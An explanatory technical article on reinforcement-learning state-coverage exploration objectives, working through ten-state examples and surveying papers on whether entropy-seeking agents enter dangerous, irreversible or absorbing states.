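# State-coverage exploration objectives and dangerous states

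## What coverage objectives reward and what makes a state dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Designers usually write the reward for a specific task, such as delivering a parcel. A state-coverage exploration objective, or coverage objective, instead rewards the agent for reaching many different states, or for learning several behaviours that an observer can tell apart by the states they lead to. Researchers use these objectives to train robots, mostly simulated ones, before anyone has decided what the robots are for. The reward depends only on where the agent goes and how often, so it does not distinguish a safe place, such as a storeroom, from a dangerous one, such as the bottom of a stairwell.

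### A robot on one floor

Suppose a wheeled robot works on one floor of a building. It can be in the corridor, the workshop, the storeroom, or at the foot of a stairwell, where it lands if it drives over the edge. These four places are its *states*. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, and *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, driving from the corridor to the workshop might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot in the corridor. If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, then the states, actions and transitions form a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

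Training commonly runs in *episodes*. The robot starts in the corridor and acts for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*. In the *reset* that follows, someone carries it back to the corridor, or a simulator puts it there effortlessly. Theorists often replace the horizon with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

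### Why train without a task

Researchers use coverage objectives mainly to prepare agents for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave several practical reasons. Practice often takes almost no resources, but people have to judge the results. It is hard to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour. When rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent gets none until it happens to reach the goal, an agent that already knows how to move around is more likely to get there. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, base their whole case on sparse rewards, arguing that the agent's early behaviour matters a great deal because it gets no feedback until it reaches the goal.

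There is some evidence that pretraining helps. For each of three simulated legged robots, Eysenbach and colleagues took the best pretrained behaviour and trained it further on a task. It learned faster than a policy that started from random weights, but they didn't count the pretraining steps in this comparison. That omission is reasonable in a simulator, but on hardware, pretraining is when a robot burns out its motors or falls down the stairs.

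### What the objectives measure

The basic quantity is the *state distribution*, also called the occupancy: the share of its time that an agent following a given policy spends in each state. For a horizon of T steps, Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, average the chance of being in state s over the steps:

ρ(s) = (1/T) · Σ P(sₜ = s), summed over t = 1 to T

Pratticò and colleagues use the discounted version:

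d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discounted occupancy of a state s is the chance of finding the robot in s if it stops after a random number of steps that averages γ/(1 − γ), or nine steps when γ = 0.9.

Suppose that in a 100-step episode the robot averages 50 steps in the corridor, 25 in the workshop, 25 in the storeroom and none at the foot of the stairs. Its state distribution is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). These are averages over episodes, so a robot that visits the workshop in half its episodes and the storeroom in the other half can have the same distribution as one that visits both in every episode.

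*State entropy* measures how evenly the distribution is spread:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

The robot's state entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Spending equal time in all four places would give the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the policy with the highest state entropy when there is no reward signal.

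If the robot skips the storeroom and spends the last 25 steps of each episode at the foot of the stairs, its state entropy is still 1.04, because the formula uses only the share of steps spent in each place, not what the place is. Entropy also rises most when the added steps go to rarely visited states. Moving one step in the hundred from the corridor to the place the robot never visits raises it from 1.04 to 1.09, and moving a second step adds less. This raises a concern about coverage objectives, because dangerous places are often ones that ordinary behaviour seldom reaches.

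State entropy is easily confused with the entropy of a policy's actions, which many algorithms add to a task reward to keep behaviour varied. *Action entropy* is the average, over the states the agent visits, of −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the chance of action a in state s. A robot that always drives clockwise round four connected rooms has an action entropy of zero and, over many laps, the maximum state entropy of 1.39. A robot stuck in a doorway, picking at random between two motor commands, neither of which moves it, has an action entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 and a state entropy of zero.

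In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe action entropy as noise along a single dominant path and state entropy as a spread over several good paths. When they put an obstacle on the best path in a simulated manipulation task, the agent trained with state entropy often went around it.

Rewarding action entropy can even help with safety, once the designers have marked what counts as failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained this way kept their distance from forbidden states. Few actions are safe beside a drop, so a policy that never falls can earn little action entropy there. The most it can earn is the natural logarithm of the number of safe actions, which is 1.39 for four actions and zero for one. This result does not carry over to an agent rewarded for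 varied states rather than varied actions.

Objectives that train several behaviours at once rely on *mutual information*. A *skill* is a policy that takes a label z as an extra input, so that each label yields its own behaviour. The mutual information between states S and labels Z is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

that is, the uncertainty about which skill is running, less the uncertainty that remains after a look at the state. Give the robot two skills and choose between them by a coin toss, so that H(Z) = ln 2 = 0.69. If one skill stays in the workshop and the other in the storeroom, a glance at the robot settles which is running, and the mutual information is 0.69, the most that two skills can reach. If both skills divide their time evenly between the two rooms, it is zero. The same quantity equals H(S) − H(S|Z), and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses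 this form to show what the objective encourages: many states for the skills taken together, few for each skill alone. Send the second skill to the foot of the stairs instead of the storeroom and the score is 0.69 again.

### Four meanings of "dangerous"

Papers on state-coverage exploration call a state or behaviour dangerous for different reasons, and much of the disagreement about coverage comes from confusing these reasons.

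A state may be *unsafe* simply because people have marked it as one to avoid. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a test room with purple circles that the agent should stay out of. Yang and Spaan assign a *cost*, a number separate from reward, and call a policy safe if its expected total cost over the horizon stays below a set limit. Such markings can miss dangerous states. Massiani and colleagues point out that some states outside the set of failure states lead into it whatever the agent does. For example, a robot rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake will fall even though it is not yet in a failure state.

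Robotics papers that discuss danger often focus on *extreme* behaviour, which is far from how the robot ordinarily moves. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) warns that flipping or rolling could damage a robot, and lists entering restricted areas as a separate concern. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) gives falling as its example. Extreme behaviour makes harm more likely but not certain, since a backflip can end in a clean landing.

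An *irreversible* state is one from which the agent cannot return to where it was. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if, from the states in question, no policy has, after every possible outcome, some chance of restoring the earlier state. By this definition, a turn that usually leaves the robot free but occasionally tips it down the stairs is irreversible.

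*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) collects physical examples of irreversible outcomes, including an object pushed off a table, a burnt-out motor, spilled grains, and a box that a robot tapes shut before putting the contents in. Irreversible outcomes are not necessarily bad, since taping a full box shut is just as permanent but is what the robot is supposed to do.

An *absorbing* state, or trap, is one that the agent can never leave. Every trap is irreversible, but some irreversible states are not traps. If the stairs lead to a basement with several rooms, the robot cannot return to the corridor but can still move among those rooms. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes this situation, in which an agent that enters an irreversible state stays among irreversible states but may move between them. (Shaik and Venkataraman use "absorbing" more broadly, for any state with no way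 back to the start, which includes the basement.) Traps can also be harmless. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) follows the standard practice of treating the goal as absorbing because the episode ends there.

| State of the robot | Marked unsafe | Extreme | Irreversible | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a wet patch that staff have taped off | yes | no | no | no |
| Spinning on two wheels, then landing upright | no | yes | no | no |
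| Roaming a basement that nobody thought to mark | no | no | yes | no |
| Parked for good after its last job | no | no | yes | yes |
| In a marked pit, upside down, with a dead motor | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### During training and afterwards

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's aim as meeting safety constraints during both training and deployment, but a method may manage only one of the two. Training is hard to make safe because the agent cannot yet predict what its actions will do. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that every interaction is in that sense exploratory and may cause a catastrophic failure. The simplest way to avoid this risk is to train in simulation, so that only the final policy can do real damage. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Divide, Discover, Deploy* before moving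 the finished skills to a real four-legged robot.

Resets can hide serious problems in training. Shaik and Venkataraman had a simulated robot arm reposition objects on a table and gradually moved the goals towards the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. Adding a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, also brought the share to zero, although objects left the table as often as before. The failures therefore occurred because the arm could not retrieve fallen objects, not because the task was harder.

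If an agent without resets has a 1% risk per step of entering a state it cannot escape, it has a 37% chance of avoiding such states for 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of avoiding them for 500. The agents in this experiment were pursuing a task, so the experiment measures how irreversibility affects learning. It does not show whether a coverage reward would make an agent enter these states more or less often.

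Coverage objectives can lead an agent to keep exploring after training. In an ordinary task, exploration is a means, and it can fade once the agent has found what works. Yang and Spaan note that novelty bonuses affect learning only temporarily, whereas maximum state entropy is a target for the final policy. A robot running such a policy keeps visiting whatever states it learned to visit. However, Pratticò and colleagues observe that some methods discover many states during pretraining and still end with a policy that stays in a small region. Such a policy could look harmless even after a very destructive training run.

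### Do coverage objectives seek harm?

Yang and Spaan think that "encouraging exploration is bound to increase safety risks", and give the example of an agent that causes a blackout by exploring the controls of a power network. Cathomen and colleagues make a similar complaint about *intrinsic rewards*, which are computed from the agent's own visits or predictions instead of from a task. They write that such rewards give no feedback on whether a behaviour is safe or physically feasible, and that the results tend to be "overly aggressive or unsafe". In some of the skills that Eysenbach and colleagues obtained, for instance, the agent falls over.

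Others reply that a trapped agent covers few states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, study agents that seek varied actions and varied next states for as long as possible. A state where the only action is to stay permanently offers neither kind of variety, so it has zero value and the agent avoids it. They call this an implicit survival instinct. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, attributes the instinct to how the modeller divides the system into actions and states, not to the pursuit of variety itself.

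Whether an agent learns to avoid a disaster also depends on what follows it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained video-game agents with a related reward, given for events they predicted badly. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already predicted well.

The reply is strongest for traps. It is weak for a marked hazard that the agent can drive across and leave, because crossing it loses no coverage and adds one more place to visit. The basement is a less clear case. An agent that falls into it loses the three places upstairs, but if the basement has thirty rooms, an agent with a coverage reward may do better to go down and never come back. Even falling into a true trap can increase the reward if it happens late enough, since a robot that goes over the edge on the last step before a reset reaches a new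 state and gives up only one step elsewhere.

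## Maximum state-entropy exploration and a ten-state example

Whether a fall on the last step raises or lowers a robot's score depends on how much later steps count, whether the score averages over many runs, and whether anyone resets the robot afterwards. Many later papers start from the objective defined by Hazan and colleagues, which maximises the entropy of the discounted state distribution d.

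### A reward for rare states

Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise entropy directly because it needs a fixed reward for each state, and the value of another visit to the storeroom depends on how often the robot already goes there. Hazan and colleagues also use a six-state example to show that entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so an algorithm that only makes local improvements may stop at a local maximum below the global one. But entropy is concave in the state distribution, and they exploit this by training a mixture of policies. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy at random from the mixture and follows it throughout, so the mixture's state distribution is the weighted average of its members' distributions.

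The algorithm starts from any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the state distribution of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, which is the rate at which entropy would rise if the agent spent slightly more time there.
3. Plan, by any ordinary method, a policy that collects nearly as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and shrink the weights of the old ones to make room.

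The gradient is −ln d(s) − 1. The −1 is the same for every state and does not affect the plan, so the reward is effectively −ln d(s). The reward is 0.69 for a state that takes up half the agent's time, 2.30 for one that takes up 10%, and 4.61 for one that takes up 1%. The least visited state always has the highest reward. An unvisited state would have an infinite reward, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant σ inside the logarithm.

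The labels do not affect these results. Swapping the labels "storeroom" and "pit" without changing the transitions would leave every reward, every entropy and the best policy the same.

*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) lets designers give some states more weight than others. In its family of objectives, the reward for a state-action pair is (μ/d)^ρ, where d is the pair's share of visits, μ is a weight the designer chooses, and ρ is at least 1. The weights must be positive, so a designer can reduce the reward for a dangerous pair but cannot set it to zero. With equal weights, the preference for rare pairs is also stronger than under entropy. A pair with a 1% share gets ten times the reward of a pair with a 10% share at ρ = 1 and a hundred times at ρ = 2, compared with twice the reward under entropy.

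### The guarantee and the experiments

Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen tolerance ε of the maximum. With |S| states, it is enough to run

(400·|S|/ε²) · ln(10 ln|S| / ε)

rounds of the loop. For ten states and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, that is about 2.2 million rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and in their simulations a small number of rounds was enough.

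One version of the proof covers an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities by trial. This agent treats a state as known only once it has taken every action there some minimum number of times. Until then, the planner values the state at the maximum possible reward, and whenever the agent gets there it takes the action it has tried least. Training therefore steers the agent toward the reachable states it knows least about and has it try every action there. For the wheeled robot, that means falling down the stairs repeatedly. The analysis also assumes that the agent can reset after each episode, which for this robot means someone has to carry it back up the stairs.

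The experiments used three standard simulations: MountainCar (an underpowered car in a valley), Pendulum, and Ant (a four-legged robot). Hazan and colleagues divided the state spaces of the first two into grids of 10 × 9 and 8 × 8 cells. The Ant's state has 29 numbers, which they reduced to seven: its position on the floor and five random combinations of the rest. Entropy rose steadily during training, and as the mixture grew, the Ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. They measured only coverage, not how often the Ant landed on its back.

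The agents also minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to d instead of maximising entropy itself. For n states, this divergence is the average over all states of ln(1/(n·d(s))). Leaving out one state of many lowers entropy only slightly, but it makes the divergence infinite because d(s) = 0 for that state. An agent trained on this divergence therefore has an even stronger reason to enter a dangerous cell at least occasionally.

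The algorithm did less well in a later comparison. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, measured the entropy of the Ant's position at 1.92 for Hazan and colleagues' method, 1.86 for random actions and 3.67 for their own method. Part of the gap from the original results arises because Mutti and colleagues scored a single batch of runs, while Hazan and colleagues scored everything collected during training. Even so, an agent trained on an objective can behave very differently from the objective's optimum, which is what the calculations below describe.

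### Nine harmless states and one hazard

Suppose there are ten states, nine harmless and one hazardous. The agent can move from any state to any other in one step, or stay where it is, and its moves always succeed. It can leave the hazard as easily as it entered. The run is long enough for the starting state not to matter. If the agent spends a share p of its time in the hazard and divides the rest evenly, its state entropy is

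H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/9)

| Share of time in the hazard | State entropy (nats) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.197 (ln 9) | 0% |
| 1% | 2.231 | 32% |
| 2% | 2.251 | 51% |
| 5% | 2.286 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.303 (ln 10) | 100% |
| 20% | 2.258 | 58% |

The optimal agent spends 10% of its time in the hazard, the same as in every other state. The first 1% brings about a third of the gain over never entering, because the reward for visiting the hazard is highest when visits are rare. An agent that spends 25% of its time there still scores slightly higher than one that never enters, and this advantage disappears at about 26%.

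Suppose the loop starts with a mixture that covers the nine harmless states evenly and never enters the hazard, with σ = 0.0005, the value the theory prescribes for ten states and a tolerance of 0.1. The gradient is then 7.60 in the hazard and 1.20 everywhere else, so the best policy is to go straight to the hazard and stay there. Adding this policy with a weight of 0.01 (far more than the theory allows, but easier to follow) raises the hazard's share to 1%. The same policy remains the best until the share reaches 10%, which takes about eleven rounds. In the finished mixture, about one run in ten goes straight to the hazard and stays there.

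A penalty for the hazard or a cap on the time spent there would change these figures, but the plain objective contains neither.

### When the hazard is a trap

Now suppose the hazard is absorbing and everything else stays the same. Each episode lasts 100 steps, after which a reset returns the agent to a harmless state without using any steps.

An even distribution requires an average of ten steps per episode in the trap. The agent can spend ten steps on each of the nine harmless states and enter the trap for the last ten. It can also enter on its first move in about a tenth of episodes (10.1%, since the first step always counts towards the starting state) and stay out of the trap in the others. A third option is to enter the trap 20 steps before the end of every second episode. All three policies reach the maximum entropy of ln 10. The objective therefore determines the average time in the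 trap but not how often the agent enters it. If entering the trap wrecks the robot, the first policy wrecks it in every episode and the second in about one in ten.

The best behavior can depend on how the entropy is defined. Hazan and colleagues average the distribution of visited states over many runs and take the entropy of that average. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, point out that an agent can score well on this measure while exploring poorly in individual runs. In their example, the agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to cover both. If it picks a room at random each time it is in the middle, it sometimes covers the same room twice, but the average over runs is even. They propose computing the entropy of each run separately and then averaging the results, which rewards an agent for remembering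 where it has been.

When runs in the ten-state example are scored one at a time, an agent that enters the dangerous state for the last ten steps scores ln 10 = 2.303 in every run. An agent that enters at once in a tenth of runs scores only about 1.98, less than the 2.197 for never entering. This scoring therefore rules out the policy with few accidents and favours the one with an accident in every episode.

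Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made a choice that has the opposite effect. They compute the entropy at each step of the episode separately and add up the results. At step 95, an agent that always enters for the last ten steps is certain to be in the trap, so the entropy at that step is zero. The best policy is now to enter on the first move in a tenth of runs and never afterwards. (They count pairs of states and actions, but this makes no difference here if every state offers the same number of actions.)

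A policy with few accidents on average can still be a bad choice for a single run. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that trains in a simulator and is then deployed for one run. They warn that a policy optimised for the average over infinitely many runs can do much worse in that one run and may behave unsafely. In the ten-state example, the robot would have a one-in-ten chance of spending its only run in the trap.

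Running a policy for more steps than it was trained for is even riskier. If the agent that enters the trap at step 91 of 100 instead runs for 1,000 steps without a reset, it spends 91% of them there, and its entropy falls from 2.303 to 0.50. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli saw a milder effect in a grid of four rooms, where a policy trained for 200-step runs covered the rooms poorly over longer ones. A simulated humanoid on open ground showed no such loss. Neither environment contained a trap, so the agent could still recover from a mistake.

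### Discounting and no resets

With a discount factor, no reset is needed. If the agent enters the trap at step n and stays, the trap's share of the discounted distribution is γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, this share is 10% if the agent enters near step 229, so all later time, which the agent spends in the trap, has a tenth of the total weight in the objective. The entry step that gives a 10% share is near 22 for γ = 0.9 and near 2,301 for γ = 0.999.

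Waiting until step 229 requires a policy that keeps track of time, but maximizing the objective does not. Hazan and colleagues note that for any policy there is one with the same discounted distribution whose choices depend only on the current state. In this example, such a policy enters the trap with a probability of about 0.11% at each step, so by step 1,000 the agent is in the trap in two runs out of three. Shaik and Venkataraman give the general rule that if the risk per step never drops below some positive level, the chance that an agent without resets ends up in an irreversible state tends to 1. Resets limit the risk to what builds up within one episode.

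Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, solved an even smaller problem exactly. The agent starts in one state and must move to one of two others, both absorbing. One action, TEST, leads to a particular trap, and which one it is would tell the agent how its world works. The other action, RANDOM, leads to either with equal probability. If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its discounted entropy is

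h(γ) + γ·h((1 + p)/2), where h(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)

The objective is highest at p = 0 for every discount factor, so the best policy is to land in a random trap, stay there and learn nothing. With γ = 0.99, the objective is 0.74 nats. But in any single run the agent sees only the start and one trap, which gives an entropy of just 0.056 nats. Nearly all the "coverage" comes from different runs ending in different traps. Viteri and colleagues add that their result concerns a single run, whereas Hazan and colleagues' learning algorithm can reset repeatedly during training. The agent in the example also cannot avoid both traps, so the example is not evidence that entropy makes an agent prefer a trap to freedom.

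Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) argue in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* that exploration calls for a long-run objective, in which later steps count in full and the agent is never reset, because a discount factor limits planning to about 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the ten-state example, if an agent ever enters the trap, the share of time it spends there approaches 1 as the run continues, so its long-run entropy is zero. It can reach ln 9 by staying out, so an agent that maximizes this objective never enters the trap.

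This conclusion requires either that the policy apply the same rule at every step, so that even a tiny chance of entering the trap eventually leads there, or that entropy be measured within a single run. If neither holds, an agent can again maximize entropy by risking the trap. If it enters with probability 0.1 on its first move and never after that, its state distribution averaged over runs still has entropy ln 10.

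| Length of a run | What the entropy measures | Best policy | Runs that end in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, then a reset | average over runs | ten steps per episode in the trap, on average | 10% to 100% |
| 100 steps, then a reset | each run separately | enter for the last ten steps | 100% |
| 100 steps, then a reset | each step separately | enter on the first move in a tenth of runs | 10% |
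| Endless, discount 0.99 | average over runs | enter near step 229, or an equivalent gamble | 10% to 100% |
| Endless, no discount | each run separately, or a policy with one fixed rule | never enter | 0% |
| Endless, no discount | average over runs, policy may change with time | enter in a tenth of runs | 10% |

The agent avoids the trap entirely in only one row, which describes a setting that experiments seldom use. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agents, which seek varied future paths instead of an even state distribution, have a different reason to avoid it.) Theoretical work often assumes that there are no traps. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli assume that every policy leads to an ergodic process, roughly one that keeps returning to all its states, and say that this lets them "exclude the presence of unsafe behaviors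 or dangerous states". Their assumption excludes traps but not hazards that the agent can leave, and such a hazard would still get 10% of the agent's visits in the ten-state example.

Sometimes the accident itself triggers the reset. In Adamczyk and colleagues' grid world, stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, so a policy has to avoid the edge to cover the grid evenly. The video-game agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* avoided dying for a similar reason. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because in some games rewarding an agent just for staying alive is enough to produce a high score. Dying then counted as an ordinary move, and the agents had a reason to avoid it only if what followed was "boring".

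Being sent back does not always deter an agent, though. Suppose the hazard in the ten-state example returns the agent to the start after one step. The agent can then visit the nine harmless states in turn, fall, and repeat the cycle. Each state takes up a tenth of the time, the entropy is ln 10, and every tenth step is a fall. The reset deters the agent only if it reduces coverage, for example because the start is many steps from any new state.

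### One intact vase and nine broken ones

Only one state in ten has been bad so far, but with physical objects, bad states often outnumber good ones. The pieces of a vase, for example, can lie on the floor in many more ways than they can form a whole vase. Suppose there are one intact arrangement and nine broken ones, and the agent can bring about any of them at any time, even by mending the vase. The agent again maximizes entropy by spending equal time in each state, so the vase is broken 90% of the time.

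Most broken vases can't be restored. If the agent can't restore the vase but can still push the pieces around, then with 100-step episodes it leaves the vase whole for ten steps and then breaks it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it also breaks the vase at about step 10. With no discount and no reset, a policy with one fixed rule has an entropy of zero if the vase stays whole forever and ln 9 if the pieces keep moving, so the agent breaks the vase. Under the same assumptions, the agent stayed out of the trap permanently because the trap had only one state and the world outside had nine. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't prevent the agent from breaking the vase, and the agent does best to make an irreversible change when it leads to more variety.

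The 90% also depends on how the designers describe the world. If they record only "intact" or "broken", the vase is broken half the time. If they distinguish 99 ways for the pieces to lie, it is broken 99% of the time. Merging or splitting states changes the optimum, though renaming them does not, and every experiment on a continuous state space requires choosing which differences to count. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, for instance, measured the Ant's entropy over its position and the orientation of its torso, so tipping onto its back put the Ant in a different state and added coverage.

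Later in the same experiment, the Ant was placed upside down and rewarded for turning over, and the pretrained policy could already do this without further training. An agent that covers many orientations has to get out of each one as well as into it. This is a benefit of coverage where recovery is possible, which is not the case for a broken vase.

### What later theory improved

Later work has mostly made the optimum easier to find. Tiapkin and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a forecaster and a sampler. The forecaster predicts each state's share of the agent's visits. The sampler earns ln(1/predicted share) for each visit, so it does best by visiting states with low predicted shares. Each round needs only one new run of the agent because the forecaster learns from the accumulated visits, whereas earlier methods had to estimate the whole state distribution from scratch every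 time.

Tiapkin and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes Hazan and colleagues' method needs includes a term that grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the tolerance. The steepest term for their own fastest method is 1/ε². Cutting the tolerance to a tenth can therefore require up to a million times as many episodes with the old method and about a hundred times as many with the new one. For deterministic worlds whose transitions the designers already know, Adamczyk and colleagues compute the policy from the transition table without running the agent, so there are no accidents during training. However, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli proved that finding the best policy for the entropy of a single run is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

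Tighter tolerances matter for safety because the hazard contributes so little to the total entropy. Never entering it lowers the maximum entropy by only 0.105 nats, from 2.303. If the agent can leave the hazard, it can be there as little as 0.1% of the time under a policy within 0.1 nats of the maximum. Under a policy within 0.01 nats, it must be there at least 6% of the time.

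## The maximum occupancy principle, which avoids death

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their agents' pursuit of varied actions and next states the maximum occupancy principle. It is the strongest counterexample to the idea that seeking entropy leads agents to ruin. The principle began as a theory of animal behaviour. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues cite newborns' motor babbling and small children's curiosity as behaviour that external rewards do not easily explain. "Occupancy" here refers to paths (sequences of actions and states), not to the state distribution.

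### The return and its recursive form

A path earns the return

R = Σ γᵗ [−α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π is the policy and p the transition probability. The return is high when the agent takes actions that its own policy makes unlikely, and when those actions have unlikely results. The weights α (above zero) and β (zero or more) set how much each kind of surprise counts. Averaged over paths, the surprises become entropies, and the value of a state is

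V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ π(a|s) [β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

where the outer sum runs over actions a and the inner one over next states s′. H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s, and H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of what happens next. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that −ln p, up to a constant factor, is the only smooth measure of surprise that falls as p rises and adds up over the steps of a path.

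In a trap, the only action is to stay, and it always succeeds. The probabilities of the action and of the resulting state are therefore both 1, so their logarithms are zero and the value is zero from then on.

### What survival is worth

Most of the simulations use α = 1 and β = 0. With these values, each step in an open room with four equally likely actions gives a reward of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 1.386 / 0.01 = 138.6 nats, compared with zero in the trap.

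The best policy gives every action a nonzero probability. When outcomes are deterministic, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)), where s′ is the next state. If one of the four actions leads to the trap and the other three lead back to the room, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the room is worth about ln 3 / 0.01 = 109.9 nats, and the agent takes the fatal action about once in 5 × 10⁴⁷ steps. A very short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, takes it 9% of the time.

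The agent also accepts some risk of death in exchange for a wider choice of actions. Suppose it must stay permanently in one of two rooms, a safe one with four actions or a dangerous one with eight, where every step could kill it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it prefers the dangerous room as long as the risk of death is below about 0.5% per step. At that limit, it would survive for about 200 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, it looks less far ahead and accepts a risk of up to 5.6%.

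### Why this is not state entropy

State entropy is calculated from all of an agent's visits pooled together, whereas path entropy measures, at each step, how unpredictable the next action and state are given the present state. The hundredth visit to the storeroom can therefore add as much path entropy as the first. The robot that circles four rooms has high state entropy but a path entropy of zero, while the robot stuck in a doorway has a path entropy of 69.3 nats at a discount factor of 0.99.

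With β = 0, the principle rewards only action entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that this matches an existing method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the task reward set to zero.

In the ten-state example, when the tenth state is a trap and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that maximises state entropy enters the trap near step 229 or takes an equivalent gamble. An agent following the maximum occupancy principle values each of the nine harmless states at ln 9 / 0.01 = 219.7 nats, and its chance of entering the trap at any step is about 4 in 10⁹⁶.

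Either of two changes to the example removes this protection. If the agent can leave the tenth state as easily as it entered, the state offers as many actions as any other, so the agent chooses among all ten at random and spends 10% of its time in the hazard, exactly as under state entropy. If each run instead lasts 100 moves, with no discounting and a reset that the agent can anticipate, its best policy makes every possible path equally likely. One path in nine then ends in the trap, usually on the last move, when entering it gives up no future choices.

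### The simulations

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in four simulated worlds where the agent could die. Their main comparison was with an agent that earned 1 for each step alive and 0 once dead. Left alone, such an agent settles into a single routine, so they made it choose at random some of the time and adjusted that share until both agents had about the same average lifetime. (For the cart and pole, they also ran it with no random choices.)

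| World | What counted as death | Length of run | Occupancy agent | Survival-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, with food in each | energy reaches zero | 50,000 steps | went everywhere unless food gave little energy | lingered at one food source |
| Mouse and cat | the cat reaches the mouse, or energy reaches zero | 5,000 steps | circled an obstacle about equally often in both directions | made 90% of its circuits clockwise |
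| Cart balancing a pole | pole tilts past 36°, or cart reaches the end of its track | 200,000 steps | swung the pole constantly | kept the pole nearly upright |
| Four-legged robot | torso touches the ground or rises too high | up to 5,000 steps | walked, jumped and spun over long distances | spent long periods almost on the spot |

In the four rooms, the survival-reward agent lived as long as the occupancy agent even when it chose at random 45% of the time. With the cat, it could choose at random only 6% of the time and still live as long. A third agent, which always moved at random, starved in the four rooms before it had seen much of them. The occupancy agent survived longer because its behaviour changed with its energy. It wandered when it was well fed, but went straight to the food, with little or no randomness, when its energy was nearly gone. The mouse likewise ran from the cat when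 it had energy to spare and risked capture when it was close to starving.

The researchers matched the agents' lifetimes, so these results show that the occupancy agent behaves more variably than a survival-seeking agent that lives equally long, not that it lives longer. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe its behaviour as "somewhat risky" once its basic needs are met, such as when the cart comes close to the end of the track.

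Giving weight to unpredictable results (β above zero) can make the agent's behavior riskier. In one version of the cart experiment, the chosen force sometimes failed on the right half of the track. Agents with β = 0 avoided that half. As β rose, agents spent more time there, and their life expectancy could fall significantly. The four-legged robot was also drawn to a noisy half of its arena as β rose, but it still survived nearly all of each 1,000-step run. In a version of the four-room experiment where one room moved the agent about at random, agents that looked further ahead spent less time in that room because they could not reliably get food there.

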